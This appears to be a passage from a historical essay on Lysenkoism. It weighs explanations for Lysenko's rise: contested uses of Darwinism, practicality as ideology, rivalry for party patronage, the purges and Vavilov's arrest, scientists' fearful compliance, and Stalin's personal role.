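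Lysenkoist writers used Darwin as a source of facts, citing mainly his books on variation in domesticated animals and plants and on cross-fertilization and self-fertilization. Darwin had reported that grafting could produce hybrids and that inbreeding did harm, and Lysenko was recommending grafting and forced crosses within a variety of wheat. Because Darwin wrote before anyone understood heredity, an accurate quotation from him could support Lysenko against a modern geneticist. The geneticist then had to say that Darwin was wrong, and Lysenko's side called the geneticist an anti-Darwinist.

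In a letter to *Pravda* after the public debate of December 1936, Nikolai Kol'tsov objected to setting genetics against Darwinism. He wrote that genetics could no more give way to Darwinism than calculus could to algebra, and that the Soviet Union could not afford to be fifty years behind in any science. Iakovlev, the commissar of agriculture, replied in April 1937 with an article called "On Darwinism and some anti-Darwinists".

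Geneticists in turn called Lysenko's retraining of plants Lamarckist at the debate, and he complained that they were always doing so. Prezent had prepared a defence. He said a Lamarckist believes that surroundings simply imprint themselves on an organism, whereas Michurin knew that an organism takes in only what its own structure allows. Few people could follow this. In 1940 Lysenko gave a simpler defence, saying that Lamarck had been a clever man whom the geneticists had made into a scarecrow, and that his principle about conditions and heredity was really Darwin's. By 1948 a cattle breeder named Vaginak Shaumian was calling the geneticists Lamarckists. He said Lamarck was a stick with two ends, and one should beat the geneticists with whichever end suited. He argued that their self-contained genes resembled Lamarck's inner drive towards progress.

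Once his position was secure, Lysenko also began to revise Darwin's theory, drawing on Engels. Darwin had taken from Thomas Malthus the idea that living things multiply faster than their means of life and so must compete. Engels had objected to this use of Malthus, and Prezent repeated the objection in a 1932 booklet. Lysenko took it up in the 1940s and in 1945 declared that there is no overpopulation in nature. This is the strongest evidence that a Marxist text influenced Lysenko's biology, since the idea came from Engels and Prezent published it before Lysenko did. But Lysenko announced it in full along with his advice on cluster planting, which depended on it. Kouprianov concludes that in every case Lysenko's theories of evolution supported a farming method he already favoured.

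Kouprianov therefore treats "Darwinism" as a label that both sides fought over, not as a set of beliefs that one could check. "Marxism" worked similarly. Each side could find Marxist passages to quote, so the texts did not decide the winner.

### Practicality as an ideology

Ideology has so far meant doctrine about nature, but the rule that practice outranks theory, with party leaders as the judges of practice, was also ideology. Joravsky gave Marxism and "the criterion of practice" separate chapters in *The Lysenko Affair*. In the later *The Stalinist Mentality and the Higher Learning* (1983), he rejected the common assumption that ideology and practicality are opposites, and argued that "practicality is itself an ideological concept". Governments have no technical standard for what is practical. Somebody has to decide which results matter, how soon they must appear and who will judge them,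 and people in different societies decide differently.

The decree of August 1931, issued during the farm crisis, contained no Marxist biology, but it was based on the assumption that a party decision could shorten a biological process. The same assumption had already appeared in economic planning. Young describes a dispute of the 1920s in which one group of economists held that a plan must respect the economy as it stood, and another that planning itself would overcome such limits. The cautious group were called "geneticists", though the word had nothing to do with genes. Stalin sided against them in 1928. An official who had lived through that dispute could easily have taken a breeder's estimate of twelve years for a new variety as another excuse.

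One objection is that every government has some idea of what is useful, and if all such ideas count as ideology, then ideology cannot explain why the Soviet government banned genetics. Other governments also wanted useful science and did not ban genetics. Joravsky partly concedes the objection when he calls Soviet history an extreme version of a change that took place throughout the twentieth century.

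The distinction between need and ideology still holds in a narrower form. Even a government with no philosophy might have tried chilled seed in 1930 if it was short of grain. But the shortage does not explain why officials accepted party approval as proof that the remedy worked, or why they treated success in a wheat field as settling whether genes exist. Those decisions followed from a rule about who may judge knowledge. The rule even covered work that promised no grain, such as Lepeshinskaia's claim about the origin of cells, which Lysenko's school supported.

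Some evidence from the end of Lysenko's career suggests that this rule was not plain dictatorship and that ideology played a part. In 1961 and 1962, Khrushchev and the Central Committee stated that the party was not competent to judge scientific questions of this kind, and recalled the sad results of earlier attempts. In January 1963 they again supported Lysenko's school, saying that its methods had succeeded in agriculture. Leaders who cared only about control would have had no reason to give up the right to judge biology. These men seem to have given it up sincerely, without noticing that they were still deciding questions of biology when they judged agricultural results.

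## Competition among scientists for official backing

Because party leaders judged biology by its usefulness, Lysenko's followers and the geneticists both tried to win them over, writing to the same offices and competing for the same institutes. After the archives opened, some historians began to count this rivalry among the main causes of Lysenkoism.

### What scientists and officials wanted from each other

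Russian scientists had also depended on patrons before the Revolution. Spinuzzi (2017), summarizing Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997), gives the example of the psychologist Georgii Chelpanov, who ran his institute on private money until 1917 and then found backers in state agencies. Under Stalin, only the state could pay for research on any significant scale, but a biologist turned down by one office could try another, such as the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture ministry or the party's Central Committee.

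Officials also needed scientists, for advice, staff and successes to report. In *Stalinist Science*, Krementsov calls the relationship a symbiosis. He thinks it is too simple to say that the party imposed its will on scientists from outside, since a leading geneticist worked for a time in the Central Committee's science department. In his view, bureaucrats and scientists together built a more frightening system of control than Western critics had imagined, though some scientists became very good at evading it or using it for their own ends.

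Most of these officials knew little biology. Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, explains that politicians seldom had plans of their own for a science but kept the right to step in on politically important matters. Rival groups of scientists therefore competed for their attention by translating theories, institutional quarrels and personal grudges into the language of current politics. The files of Agitprop, the Central Committee's propaganda department, are full of letters in which scholars denounced or complained about colleagues. The staff could give serious attention to only a few of them.

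If this account is right, the scientists' political arguments should have changed whenever party policy did, even without new findings about heredity. The geneticists' arguments changed in this way three times between 1936 and 1948.

### Who gained from the attack on the old specialists

Historians often list careerism, the pursuit of promotion ahead of truth, among the causes of Lysenkoism. Young agronomists had unusual opportunities for careerism because trained staff were scarce and, from 1928, there was a campaign against specialists from the tsarist era. Borinskaya and colleagues write that in the 1930s the state required institutions to replace the old educated class with people from worker and peasant families. According to Young, the party made similar choices among writers and economic planners, promoting people who accepted political control rather than those who wanted independence.

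Lysenko's own career showed how far such a person could go. He became president of the Lenin Academy at 39 and, the same year, a deputy head of the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature. A year later he joined the ruling council of the Academy of Sciences. He immediately used these positions to put supporters in charge of agricultural and biological institutions, so junior researchers could see that supporting him could lead to promotion.

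The French philosopher Dominique Lecourt, whom Young quotes, thought individual ambition was only part of the explanation. Lysenko's followers on state farms and breeding stations formed a privileged group between the ordinary collective farmers and the party. People called them "agricultural Stakhanovites", after the coal miner whose output records the party held up as an example. Lecourt saw Lysenkoism as the ideology of this group, which would explain why so many of its members supported Lysenko even though they had no prospect of getting their own institutes.

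Class background and training do not explain everyone's choice. Lysenko's parents were well-to-do peasants at a time when the government was driving richer peasants off their land, though his admirers simply called him a peasant's son. Iohann Eichfeld had studied under Vavilov, so poor training cannot explain why he sided with Lysenko. After Vavilov's arrest, Eichfeld became head of Vavilov's plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers.

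Careerism also depends on someone powerful to reward it. It helps explain why Lysenko never ran short of supporters after about 1935, but in 1929 an ambitious agronomist had no particular reason to choose him.

### The debate of December 1936

Lysenko's opponents themselves called for the first public debate. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, his growing influence over research, teaching and farm policy had alarmed them, and the two sides were already arguing in newspapers and journals. The Lenin Academy, where Lysenko was not yet president, held a special session for the debate.

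Lysenko and his colleagues from Odessa called genetics foreign, idealistic and bourgeois, and described their own Michurinist biology as native, materialist and proletarian. They also brought up the old connection between genetics and eugenics.

The geneticists and breeders criticized Lysenko's experiments in detail, but they also made political arguments. They said that Mendel's laws and Morgan's chromosome theory were materialist, and they presented themselves as opponents of fascism. They and their British and American colleagues were preparing a panel against "racist and fascist perversions" of genetics for the international congress due in Moscow in August 1937. Their antifascism suited a government then campaigning against Hitler, and it gave officials a reason to want the congress.

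The session had mixed results for the geneticists. The Lenin Academy granted considerable funds to expand genetics research, but the Politburo postponed the congress, partly because of Lysenko's attack, and the geneticists lost authority with the officials above the academy. Between 1937 and 1939 Michurinist biology began to appear in textbooks for schools, agricultural colleges and universities.

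The geneticists' gain also depended on who ran the academy. In April 1937 Lysenko complained to the governing board that the academy's leaders were giving his work poor support. The political police shot the president and two of his deputies soon afterwards, and in 1938 Lysenko took over the academy, which had promised money for genetics.

### The debate of October 1939

With Lysenko presiding over the Lenin Academy, a group of geneticists appealed to the party by writing to Andrei Zhdanov, a secretary of the Central Committee and one of Stalin's lieutenants. Their letter led to a second week-long debate, at the Marx-Engels-Lenin Institute in Moscow. Party philosophers who edited the journal *Under the Banner of Marxism* judged it.

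Most speakers repeated what they had said in 1936. But after the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939, Lysenko stopped calling genetics a fascist science, and the geneticists said less about the antifascism of their British and American colleagues.

The philosophers upheld the geneticists' main complaint when they rebuked Lysenko for misusing his offices, but he kept those offices. The geneticists' science, meanwhile, had now been officially judged impractical and anti-Darwinist.

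The geneticists may have had no better option, because Lysenko controlled the academy where they would otherwise have made their case. But by asking party philosophers to restrain him, they also let the philosophers rule on whether genetics was useful and whether it agreed with Darwin.

### The second front, 1945 to 1947

The war improved the geneticists' position. Radar, antibiotics and other wartime advances had raised the prestige of science, and the alliance with Britain and the United States let Soviet scientists renew contacts lost in the late 1930s. Biologists of many specialties complained to the Central Committee about Lysenko's intolerance of criticism and his use of official measures against opponents. In December 1945 leaders of the Academy of Sciences protested against Lysenko's election to its ruling council, citing his poor scientific reputation.

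Zhebrak was in the best position to exploit the change, because he worked in Agitprop in 1945 and 1946. According to Kojevnikov, he wrote to the Central Committee that Lysenko's monopoly was damaging the reputation of Soviet science among the Western Allies. He also lobbied for a second institute of genetics in the Academy of Sciences, with himself as director. To strengthen his argument about reputation, he asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" by criticizing Lysenko in public. The phrase came from the war, when Stalin pressed his allies to invade Western Europe.

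In the summer of 1945 Western geneticists learned that their Soviet colleagues "personally and confidentially ask for support" and that the Soviet government was inclined to listen to foreign opinion. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov call the Western response a well-coordinated campaign. Dobzhansky translated Lysenko's treatise *Heredity and Its Variability* so that other scientists could judge it. British plant scientists wrote a book-length analysis of Lysenko's research, and scientific journals published more than a dozen critical reviews and articles. One reviewer called his work "a mixture of logical and illogical methods and procedures". The word "Lysenkoism" dates from this campaign.

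Soviet geneticists prepared Russian translations of the main Western works that combined genetics with Darwin's theory of evolution. These works were the best answer to the charge that genetics was anti-Darwinist, which the philosophers had upheld in 1939.

The campaign made a serious impression on Soviet officials. In the autumn of 1946 the Academy of Sciences elected Dubinin a corresponding member, the rank below full academician, and went ahead with plans for an institute under him. Geneticists were also competing with one another for posts, and Zhebrak had wanted that institute for himself. Kojevnikov suggests that he lost his chance because somebody complained that too many Agitprop workers were seeking election to the academy.

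In the summer of 1947 the Soviet government turned from cooperation with its wartime allies to confrontation. Geneticists had argued that Lysenko embarrassed the country in front of Britain and America, but officials no longer cared about that and now regarded praise from Western scientists as a reason for suspicion. Lysenko and his allies used the geneticists' foreign connections to discredit them, particularly Zhebrak and Dubinin, and ran a press campaign for Lysenko's doctrine as "Soviet creative Darwinism".

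Zhebrak chose the strongest argument available to him in 1945. An argument about harvests might have persuaded fewer officials then, but Lysenko could not have used it as evidence of disloyalty two years later.

### Discussion as a game with rules

Another opportunity for the geneticists soon came from party life. In June 1947 Andrei Zhdanov called the country's philosophers together to discuss a textbook by Georgii Aleksandrov, the head of Agitprop. Aleksandrov normally gave them instructions. Nearly fifty of them criticized his book over more than a week, knowing that Stalin disliked it but not exactly why. Aleksandrov thanked his critics, listed his mistakes and did not defend himself. In September he lost his party post and became director of the Institute of Philosophy, where many of his critics worked.

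Kojevnikov uses this meeting to show that the party had several kinds of discussion, each with its own rules. In a *diskussiia* (disputation), members could disagree in public because the leaders had not yet decided. In an *obsuzhdenie*, they considered a decision the leaders had already made and were expected to praise it. In *kritika i samokritika* (criticism and self-criticism), subordinates could attack a superior, who had to confess, while a more senior official acted as referee. A party congress ended an argument for good, and the losers then had to "disarm" by giving up their views and their organization.

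Party members learned these rules by watching and taking part. Kojevnikov calls the meetings ritual games because their form was fixed but their outcome often depended on how people played. He thinks politicians introduced them into science from late 1947 because they believed criticism from below would prevent stagnation. Scientists also had more at stake, since a secret decree of March 1946 had raised their salaries to the highest level in Soviet history.

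Lysenko's opponents quickly took the new opportunity. In November 1947 he published an article denying competition within a species, and four biologists, including the evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen, replied jointly to it in the newspaper *Literaturnaia gazeta*. With Agitprop's silent permission, biologists criticized him at conferences in Moscow that winter. Several of them also visited Iurii Zhdanov, Andrei's son, who became head of Agitprop's science section in December.

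On 10 April 1948 the younger Zhdanov lectured to party propagandists on Darwinism. He said that both schools of biology had achievements and that both had gone too far. He blamed Lysenko for suppressing other approaches and called for an end to monopolies in science. The geneticists had changed their case once more. In 1945 they had said that Lysenko harmed relations with the Allies, and now they complained that he prevented free criticism, the party's new slogan.

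Zhdanov had said that he was giving a personal opinion, and he had not secured clear approval from his superiors. Lysenko was not invited but listened in secret. Under the rules, he should have confessed his faults, because he was the powerful man being criticized. Instead he wrote to Stalin, presenting himself as the leader of a persecuted minority, and complained about Zhdanov, which made Zhdanov the official who had to answer criticism. Stalin sided with Lysenko that June.

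The Lenin Academy's session in August followed the model of a party congress. Lysenko's side prepared it quickly, and most of his opponents outside the academy did not know about it. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport found out by chance and got into the building with difficulty. When Zhukovskii asked for a free *diskussiia* somewhere else, Nikolai Nuzhdin, a follower of Lysenko, answered that the *diskussiia* had ended with the debate of 1939 and that the geneticists had engaged in factional struggle since then. The geneticists had asked for the 1939 debate to protect themselves, but Lysenko's side now cited it as proof that they had refused to give up their opposition.

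Kojevnikov's best evidence that the outcomes of these contests were not fixed in advance comes from linguistics. The followers of Nikolai Marr, whose theory tied language to social class, copied the titles of their main speeches in October 1948 from Lysenko's address and then silenced their opponents one institute at a time. By early 1950 they had almost won. That April Georgian party leaders introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, a linguist who opposed Marr, and Stalin asked him to write an article. *Pravda* printed it in May as the opening of a debate. In June Stalin joined the debate and accused Marr's school of suppressing criticism. Traditional comparative linguistics, which linguists abroad practised, then returned to favour. Siegelbaum likewise concludes that scholars could not predict which faction would gain the party's approval.

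The August session fits this description less well. Stalin had edited Lysenko's address before the meeting opened, and deJong-Lambert and Krementsov write that officials had carefully planned the whole event. Kojevnikov argues that Lysenko still had to prove he could command a majority, since the party did not announce its support until the last day. That is possible, but by then only one result was likely, whereas the outcome had been much less certain in April.

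The historian Lorenz Erren doubts that people could learn the rules well enough to play. They did not know how to reconcile the call for criticism with official ideology in each case, so they were playing what he calls "Soviet roulette". The younger Zhdanov's mistake supports this view. Although he had grown up in a leading party family and his father was the main promoter of criticism and self-criticism, he misjudged his moment and had to write a letter of repentance. Kojevnikov would reply that he broke a rule by acting as a referee without authority. But Zhdanov can't have used that rule to plan his moves if he learned it only after breaking it.

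### How close the geneticists came to winning

Kojevnikov believes that Lysenko had almost lost by April 1948. Lysenko himself seems to have been worried. He asked Stalin whether the party had lost trust in him, and in May he offered the agriculture minister his resignation as president of the Lenin Academy. But he was skilled at presenting himself as a victim, so the offer may have been a way to force a decision.

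Borinskaya and colleagues reject this view and write that Lysenko was "guaranteed to win". They point to the Cold War, the postwar famine and his personal connection with Stalin. In late 1946 Stalin gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a branching wheat, and Lysenko promised to turn it into a high-yielding crop within two or three years. In October 1947 Stalin replied to a letter from Lysenko and promised him the party's support.

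That promise came more than five months before the younger Zhdanov's lecture. Zhdanov and the biologists his lecture encouraged can hardly have known about it. Borinskaya and her co-authors therefore have the better case for 1948, because Stalin had already privately told Lysenko that he supported him.

They are less convincing about 1945 and 1946. The geneticists had a sympathetic official in Agitprop, foreign support that the government valued and an ally newly elected to the Academy of Sciences. They came close to getting a second institute, which would have given them secure posts and students. But they had no real prospect of removing Lysenko, who kept the presidency of the Lenin Academy and the existing Institute of Genetics throughout. Historians may disagree partly because they define winning differently.

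The geneticists also relied on weaker patrons. Their contacts ran mainly through Agitprop, which answered to Andrei Zhdanov, while Lysenko had the support of the agricultural bureaucracy. In July 1948 Zhdanov went on leave, and his rival Malenkov replaced him as head of the Central Committee's secretariat and took over supervision of its agricultural department. Kojevnikov cannot say whether the lecture by Zhdanov's son helped to bring Zhdanov down, or whether Zhdanov's decline allowed the agricultural officials to win.

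### Unequal competitors

Joravsky reviewed *Stalinist Science* for *Nature* in 1997 under the title "Struggles to Beat the System". The title implies a conflict between scientists and a system that Krementsov had described them as sharing. Scientists and officials were not equals, though talk of competition and symbiosis can make them sound so. Andrei Zhdanov could close a geneticist's laboratory, but no geneticist had comparable power over him. Officials also decided when a debate would take place, who would judge it and when it was over. The scientists were unequal among themselves too, since from 1938 Lysenko headed the academy that employed many of his rivals.

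The objection applies better to a loose use of the word "competition" than to Krementsov's own account, in which the symbiosis made control harsher. Kojevnikov even argues that Krementsov overstates the party's push for control. Krementsov interprets the postwar discussions as an attempt by party agencies to gain complete control over scientists, and Kojevnikov replies that this generalizes from biology alone and that the discussions changed little in most other fields.

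Joravsky had different complaints about Kojevnikov's approach. He welcomed a history that did not simply divide Soviet scientists into heroes and villains, but thought that studying rituals hid the moral differences between people, some of whom had refused to play by the party's rules. He also believed that Stalin's intervention in linguistics in 1950 began his retreat from party control of science.

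Kojevnikov, in *Toward a Post-Cold War Historiography*, replied that he was postponing moral judgement, because a historian has to know what role someone was expected to play before judging how he played it. His example is the physiologist Leon Orbeli, who protested at a 1950 meeting on his own field against the accusatory style of criticism. The audience was angrier about this breach of the rules than about his supposed scientific errors, and Orbeli had to make a second, humbler speech. Knowing the rules makes his protest look braver. Kojevnikov also denied any retreat in 1950, since the linguists' debate followed the same rules as the biologists' but had a better result.

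Competition alone does not explain why Lysenko won, because both sides competed in much the same way. The geneticists wrote letters, found patrons and followed changes in policy about as skilfully as Lysenko did, and in 1945 they did it better. Kojevnikov attributes much of the difference in outcome to chance. Thousands of people wrote to Stalin, and nobody could predict whose letter would reach his desk and move him. Chance may explain why Stalin heard from Chikobava in 1950, but it is a weaker explanation in Lysenko's case, because Stalin had been giving him wheat and answering his letters for more than a year before the lecture that provoked Lysenko's final appeal.

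## What the arrests of scientists explain

Lysenko's followers and the geneticists sent their letters to the same offices, but from 1936 they were writing during a wave of arrests. In the Great Purge of 1936 to 1938 the political police, the NKVD, shot nearly 700,000 people, most on invented charges. The police may have arrested scientists because they opposed Lysenko, or for reasons unrelated to heredity, which would still have left posts for him to fill. Either could have led to his appointment as president of the Lenin Academy in 1938.

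### Whom the police shot

According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the police shot 12 of the Lenin Academy's 52 academicians between 1936 and 1938, including its president, Aleksandr Muralov. Lysenko complained about Muralov and his deputies, Bondarenko and Meister, in April 1937, and all three died soon afterwards.

In *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, Harper (2017) interprets the arrests as a campaign against the science of genetics. He writes that the destruction was "largely focused specifically on genetics and geneticists", and that the December 1936 debate served to identify the people who would later suffer.

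A death rate of 23 per cent is terrible, but high office of any kind was dangerous in those years. Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that 98 of the 139 people elected to the Central Committee in 1934, or 70 per cent, had been arrested and shot. The heads of the Lenin Academy were also held responsible for farming, which was in a bad state. Muralov was in further danger because his brother Nikolai, an old ally of Trotsky, had been condemned at a Moscow show trial in January 1937. In 1938 the police also shot Iakovlev, who had been one of Lysenko's most useful patrons as commissar of agriculture.

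The speakers at the December 1936 debate offer a better test of Harper's claim. The best-known Soviet scientists who criticized Lysenko there were Vavilov, Kol'tsov, Serebrovskii, Konstantinov and Lisitsyn. If the police had used the debate to choose whom to arrest, these men should have been among the first. The police arrested none of them during the purge, and later arrested only Vavilov. Kol'tsov did lose his posts, and Harper leaves open whether his sudden death in 1940 was natural.

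Harper's strongest case is Solomon Levit, who ran the Institute of Medical Genetics in Moscow. The authorities closed it early in 1937, and the police shot Levit. He studied human heredity, which officials associated with eugenics and, by then, with Nazi Germany, so his subject probably counted against him. But he was also a committed communist whose political past put him in danger in 1937, whatever his views on Lysenko's claims about wheat. Sheehan, in *Lysenko and Lysenkoism*, lists him among the militant Morganists of 1930, whose cause many people linked with Deborin's philosophy. After the party condemned Deborin, several geneticists were labelled "menshevising idealists" and lost their posts at the Communist Academy.

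The purge also reached scientists in other fields. *Anti-science kills*, an article about attacks on biomedicine, names astrophysics as another target. The Iofe Center's archive page *Vavilov Nikolay Ivanovich* refers to an article on the Leningrad astronomers whom the police arrested for "sabotage" in the study of a solar eclipse. High rank did not protect a family either, as Kojevnikov notes in *President of Stalin's Academy*, since even the Politburo members Molotov and Kalinin had convicts among their closest relatives.

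Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* has a section on terror and an appendix called "Repressed Specialists". Historians need such a list of victims, but to learn whom the police were targeting they also need to know who escaped and what both groups thought of Lysenko. Suppose that 20 of the 52 academicians had openly opposed him. If the police chose their 12 victims without regard to biology, four or five of the dead would be opponents on average, and there would be nine or more by chance in fewer than one case in a hundred. Nine dead opponents would therefore be good evidence of targeting, while five would be no evidence. Historians cannot yet do this calculation for geneticists and agronomists as a whole, because the exact losses in those fields are unknown.

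### Vavilov's plant institute

The All-Union Institute of Plant Industry in Leningrad, which Vavilov directed until 1940, was different. Borinskaya and her co-authors count at least 10 leading researchers there who were arrested and then shot or died in prison. Another 12 were released after many years in prison or exile. More than 26 lost their jobs when Eichfeld took over after Vavilov's arrest. The co-authors say the list is far from complete.

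They compare this with Nazi Germany, where the regime murdered two biologists and dismissed 39 for political or racial reasons. The institute's total is larger, at 48 or more against 41, and the difference looks small only because the totals include dismissals. At least 22 people from this one Soviet institute were imprisoned or killed, compared with two biologists in all of Germany.

Not all of these arrests had to do with genetics. In 1937 the police arrested Viktoria Matskevich, who worked at the institute and was a close friend of Vavilov's wife, on a false charge of spying. Her family later learned that she had been sentenced to be shot. The authorities exiled her husband, Fyodor Likhonos, who also worked there, to the Arkhangelsk region, and he returned to the institute only in 1959. Vavilov's son Yuri, a physicist who grew up with their daughter, tells the story in his book about his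 father and uncle (Vavilov (2008), *В долгом поиске*, "In a Long Search"). As far as he reports, neither took part in the quarrel with Lysenko.

Lysenko's role in the arrests is easier to see after 1939. At the height of the purge he had accused geneticists of obstructing his methods, naming Vavilov and Georgii Karpechenko, who headed genetics at the institute. Both men died after being arrested, but the police didn't arrest them until the purge had been over for more than a year. If the police had simply been acting on Lysenko's accusations, they could have arrested both men in 1937.

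### How Vavilov came to be arrested

By 1939 Vavilov had stopped looking for common ground. Harper, quoting Medvedev, reports that Vavilov told colleagues at his institute that March, "We shall go to the pyre, we shall burn". He said it was impossible to retreat from a fact just because people in high posts wished it. The New York Review of Books reports that Lysenko told Vavilov at a meeting that year, "I do not recognize Mendelism".

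In June, Prezent and Lysenko wrote to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, to complain that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet and that he and other geneticists were trying to make it look as if science was being persecuted in the Soviet Union. By this reasoning, protesting against the treatment of geneticists was itself a political offence.

On 16 July Lavrentii Beria, the head of the NKVD, wrote to Molotov asking for his consent to arrest Vavilov. Military Review's *The flourishing of "proletarian science"* prints the request. Beria justified it by saying that since Lysenko's appointment Vavilov and the "bourgeois school" of formal genetics had organized "a systematic campaign to discredit Lysenko as a scientist". Military Review is a popular Russian site with rough English, so the quoted wording may not be exact.

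Borinskaya and her co-authors write that the complaint "prompted" the arrest. The complaint and Beria's letter support a connection. Both were sent to Molotov, about five weeks apart, and both turned criticism of Lysenko into a crime against the state. Beria's letter may well be a reply to a query from Molotov about the complaint. Because it is an internal document, written before the police had to construct a case, it is also a better guide to their reasons than the charges of treason, spying and sabotage.

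However, the police did not arrest Vavilov until 6 August 1940, nearly thirteen months after Beria's request. In between, he argued against Lysenko for a week in front of the party's philosophers. The delay is hard to explain if the complaint was enough to have him arrested. Military Review suggests that the police waited until France had fallen and foreigners were too busy to ask about him. That is plausible, since Vavilov was the Soviet biologist best known abroad, but it is a guess. Molotov may also have hesitated, or referred the question to Stalin.

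The state had other reasons to suspect Vavilov. His father, a wealthy Moscow businessman, had emigrated to Bulgaria in 1918 and returned ten years later with Nikolai's help. Vavilov himself had travelled widely and wrote constantly to foreign scientists. The state also distrusted scientists trained under the tsar, although Lewontin and Levins, quoted by Young, count Vavilov among the early enthusiasts for socialism. The police could have found grounds to arrest him without Lysenko's help. The letters show that the quarrel was the stated reason in July 1939 and that Lysenko and Prezent had supplied that reason, but they don't show that Vavilov would otherwise have been safe.

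The police arrested him on a collecting expedition and searched his Leningrad flat the next day. A court sentenced him to death in July 1941, and the authorities moved him to Saratov that October. They later commuted the sentence, but by then he was starving.

Historians began to study these documents late. The state cleared Vavilov's name in 1955, but censors kept anyone from publishing the facts of his imprisonment and death until the autumn of 1987. The Great Soviet Encyclopedia of 1972 said only that his scientific work "was interrupted in 1940".

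Lysenko took over the Institute of Genetics in 1940 only after the police arrested its director, Vavilov. Saito (2013), in *The Institute of Genetics from 1939 to 1940*, argues that around April, a few months before the arrest, the geneticists there were still more influential than Lysenko's school, despite the offices he held. His efforts to establish a base inside the institute had met with resistance. This contradicts the usual story, in which Lysenko steadily overpowered the institute and Vavilov was its martyr. Without the arrest, Lysenko might have had to wait years to become director.

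### Fear and false agreement

Arrests also changed the behaviour of scientists who were never arrested. A biologist who doubted Lysenko in 1938 was unlikely to change policy by saying so and risked going to prison. It was sensible to keep quiet, or to praise Michurinist biology in the first paragraph of an article and report ordinary research in the rest.

A few arrests can silence many people in this way. Suppose 80 of 100 biologists think Lysenko is wrong. Ten of the 80 will say so whatever happens, thirty will speak if at least ten others are speaking, and forty will speak if at least forty others are. All 80 end up speaking. But if the police arrest five of the first ten, only five people are speaking, so the thirty stay silent, and the forty do too. An outsider would count five critics among the remaining 95 biologists, although 75 of them still think Lysenko is wrong.

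Danger to other people could give even a brave scientist another reason to stay silent. Iurii Polianskii, a zoologist and war veteran, lost his post at Leningrad University after the 1948 session. Speaking there about those years in 1987, he recalled, "You were not afraid for yourself". He had feared that he would break under torture and incriminate his friends.

It is hard to prove that a scientist's support for Lysenko was insincere, because frightened people rarely wrote down what they thought. Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's younger brother, is an exception. He was a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences from 1945. In August 1948 he declared that Lysenko's ideas were scientifically correct and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology" from the academy, but in his diary he wrote, "Everything is so sad and shameful". In return for his public support, he was allowed to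 conduct the purge of the academy himself, and so it lost fewer biologists than the universities did.

Other cases are less clear. According to Borinskaya and her co-authors, Eichfeld understood well what genetics had done for plant breeding, but he told the 1948 session that he used Lysenko's methods. By then he had been running Vavilov's institute for years, and both fear and ambition were reasons for him to support Lysenko.

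One way to tell fear from belief is to look at times when the danger changed but the evidence about plants did not. Many complaints about Lysenko came in when the war ended and the political climate eased, and scientists wrote their joint letter against him two years after Stalin's death. At the 1948 session, three of the eight speakers who had defended genetics recanted as soon as Lysenko revealed that the party had approved his address, though they had seen no new evidence about heredity.

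The arrests considerably weaken the bottom-up explanation for the years after 1936. If scientists were silent because they feared the police, Roll-Hansen cannot use their silence to show that they had lost their independent judgement. This objection has limits, because fear never silenced everyone, and biologists went on criticizing Lysenko in public until 1948.

Scientists also helped to produce the fear. Beria could cite a campaign against Lysenko only because a biologist and a philosopher of biology had complained of one. They needed a police state to act on their complaint, but the police also relied on informants to tell them which biologists to distrust.

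### The years before 1936

Lysenko's laboratory, the order to vernalize and his seat in the Lenin Academy all came before the Great Purge, so the purge cannot explain them. But repression had begun before 1936. The police jailed Aleksandr Chaianov, a leading agricultural economist, in 1930. Sheehan describes a vicious 1931 article in the newspaper *Ekonomicheskaya zhizn* by Kol, an unsuccessful subordinate of Vavilov, who accused him of separating theory from practice and advised him to stop collecting exotic plants. The government set Vavilov's institute impossible targets that year, and in 1934 it summoned him to explain the separation of theory from practice in the Lenin Academy.

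Vavilov therefore had a reason to praise something practical a year before he described Lysenko's "remarkable discovery" in Ithaca, so we can be a little less sure that he was sincere in 1932 than his scientific interest in vernalization would suggest. But he then stood to lose mainly money and position, and he was still arguing openly with officials about how long it takes to breed a new variety. The four experts of 1929 also had mainly money and position to lose, and they felt free enough to ask in a national newspaper for trials.

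Sheehan also finds that at the December 1936 session the geneticists readily conceded that Lysenko's agronomy had value. Vavilov approved of his theory that plants develop in phases and of his advice to plant potatoes in summer. Vavilov had praised Lysenko's physiology for years, so he probably meant it. Other speakers may have made concessions only so that they would be allowed to attack Lysenko's genetics, but their speeches would read the same if they were sincere.

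The arrests also don't explain the date of the ban. The police killed most of their victims in 1937 and 1938, and Vavilov was in prison by 1940, yet genetics remained legal until 1948. The authorities then enforced the ban mainly by dismissing people.

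## Stalin's own part

The police had done most of their killing by the end of 1938, but Soviet universities still taught genetics in 1948, and it took a decision by Stalin to end the teaching. Zhores Medvedev and Valery Soyfer, whose books did much to establish the top-down explanation, put Stalin and his dictatorship at the centre of the whole affair.

### The case Medvedev and Soyfer make

Medvedev argues in his 2003 chapter that Lysenko was untouchable mainly because Stalin was a convinced Lamarckian. In Medvedev's account, Stalin already believed that people could remake plants by changing their conditions, and Lysenko invented evidence to please him. Medvedev thus disagrees with the many writers who have credited Lysenko with an almost hypnotic hold over Soviet leaders.

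Soyfer blames the dictatorship more than Stalin's opinions about heredity. The leaders believed Lysenko's promises and had the power to make everyone else act as if they believed them too.

Medvedev's version depends on Stalin having held these views before Lysenko could have taught them to him, and some evidence suggests he did. Medvedev traces them to "Anarchism or Socialism?", an article Stalin wrote in 1906, when Lysenko was a child. He also describes Stalin's one hobby, growing southern plants in greenhouses attached to his country houses. Molotov recalled Stalin cutting slices of lemon for a visiting Georgian party leader, making him praise them and boasting that he had grown them in Moscow. Stalin then pressed the Georgians to plant more lemons and ordered others planted in the Crimea, where frost killed them.

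Some of these schemes worked. Soviet farms learned to grow tea around Krasnodar and peanuts in southern Ukraine, so Stalin had seen experts' caution proved wrong. But tea can grow in a new region without any change in its heredity if the conditions there suit it.

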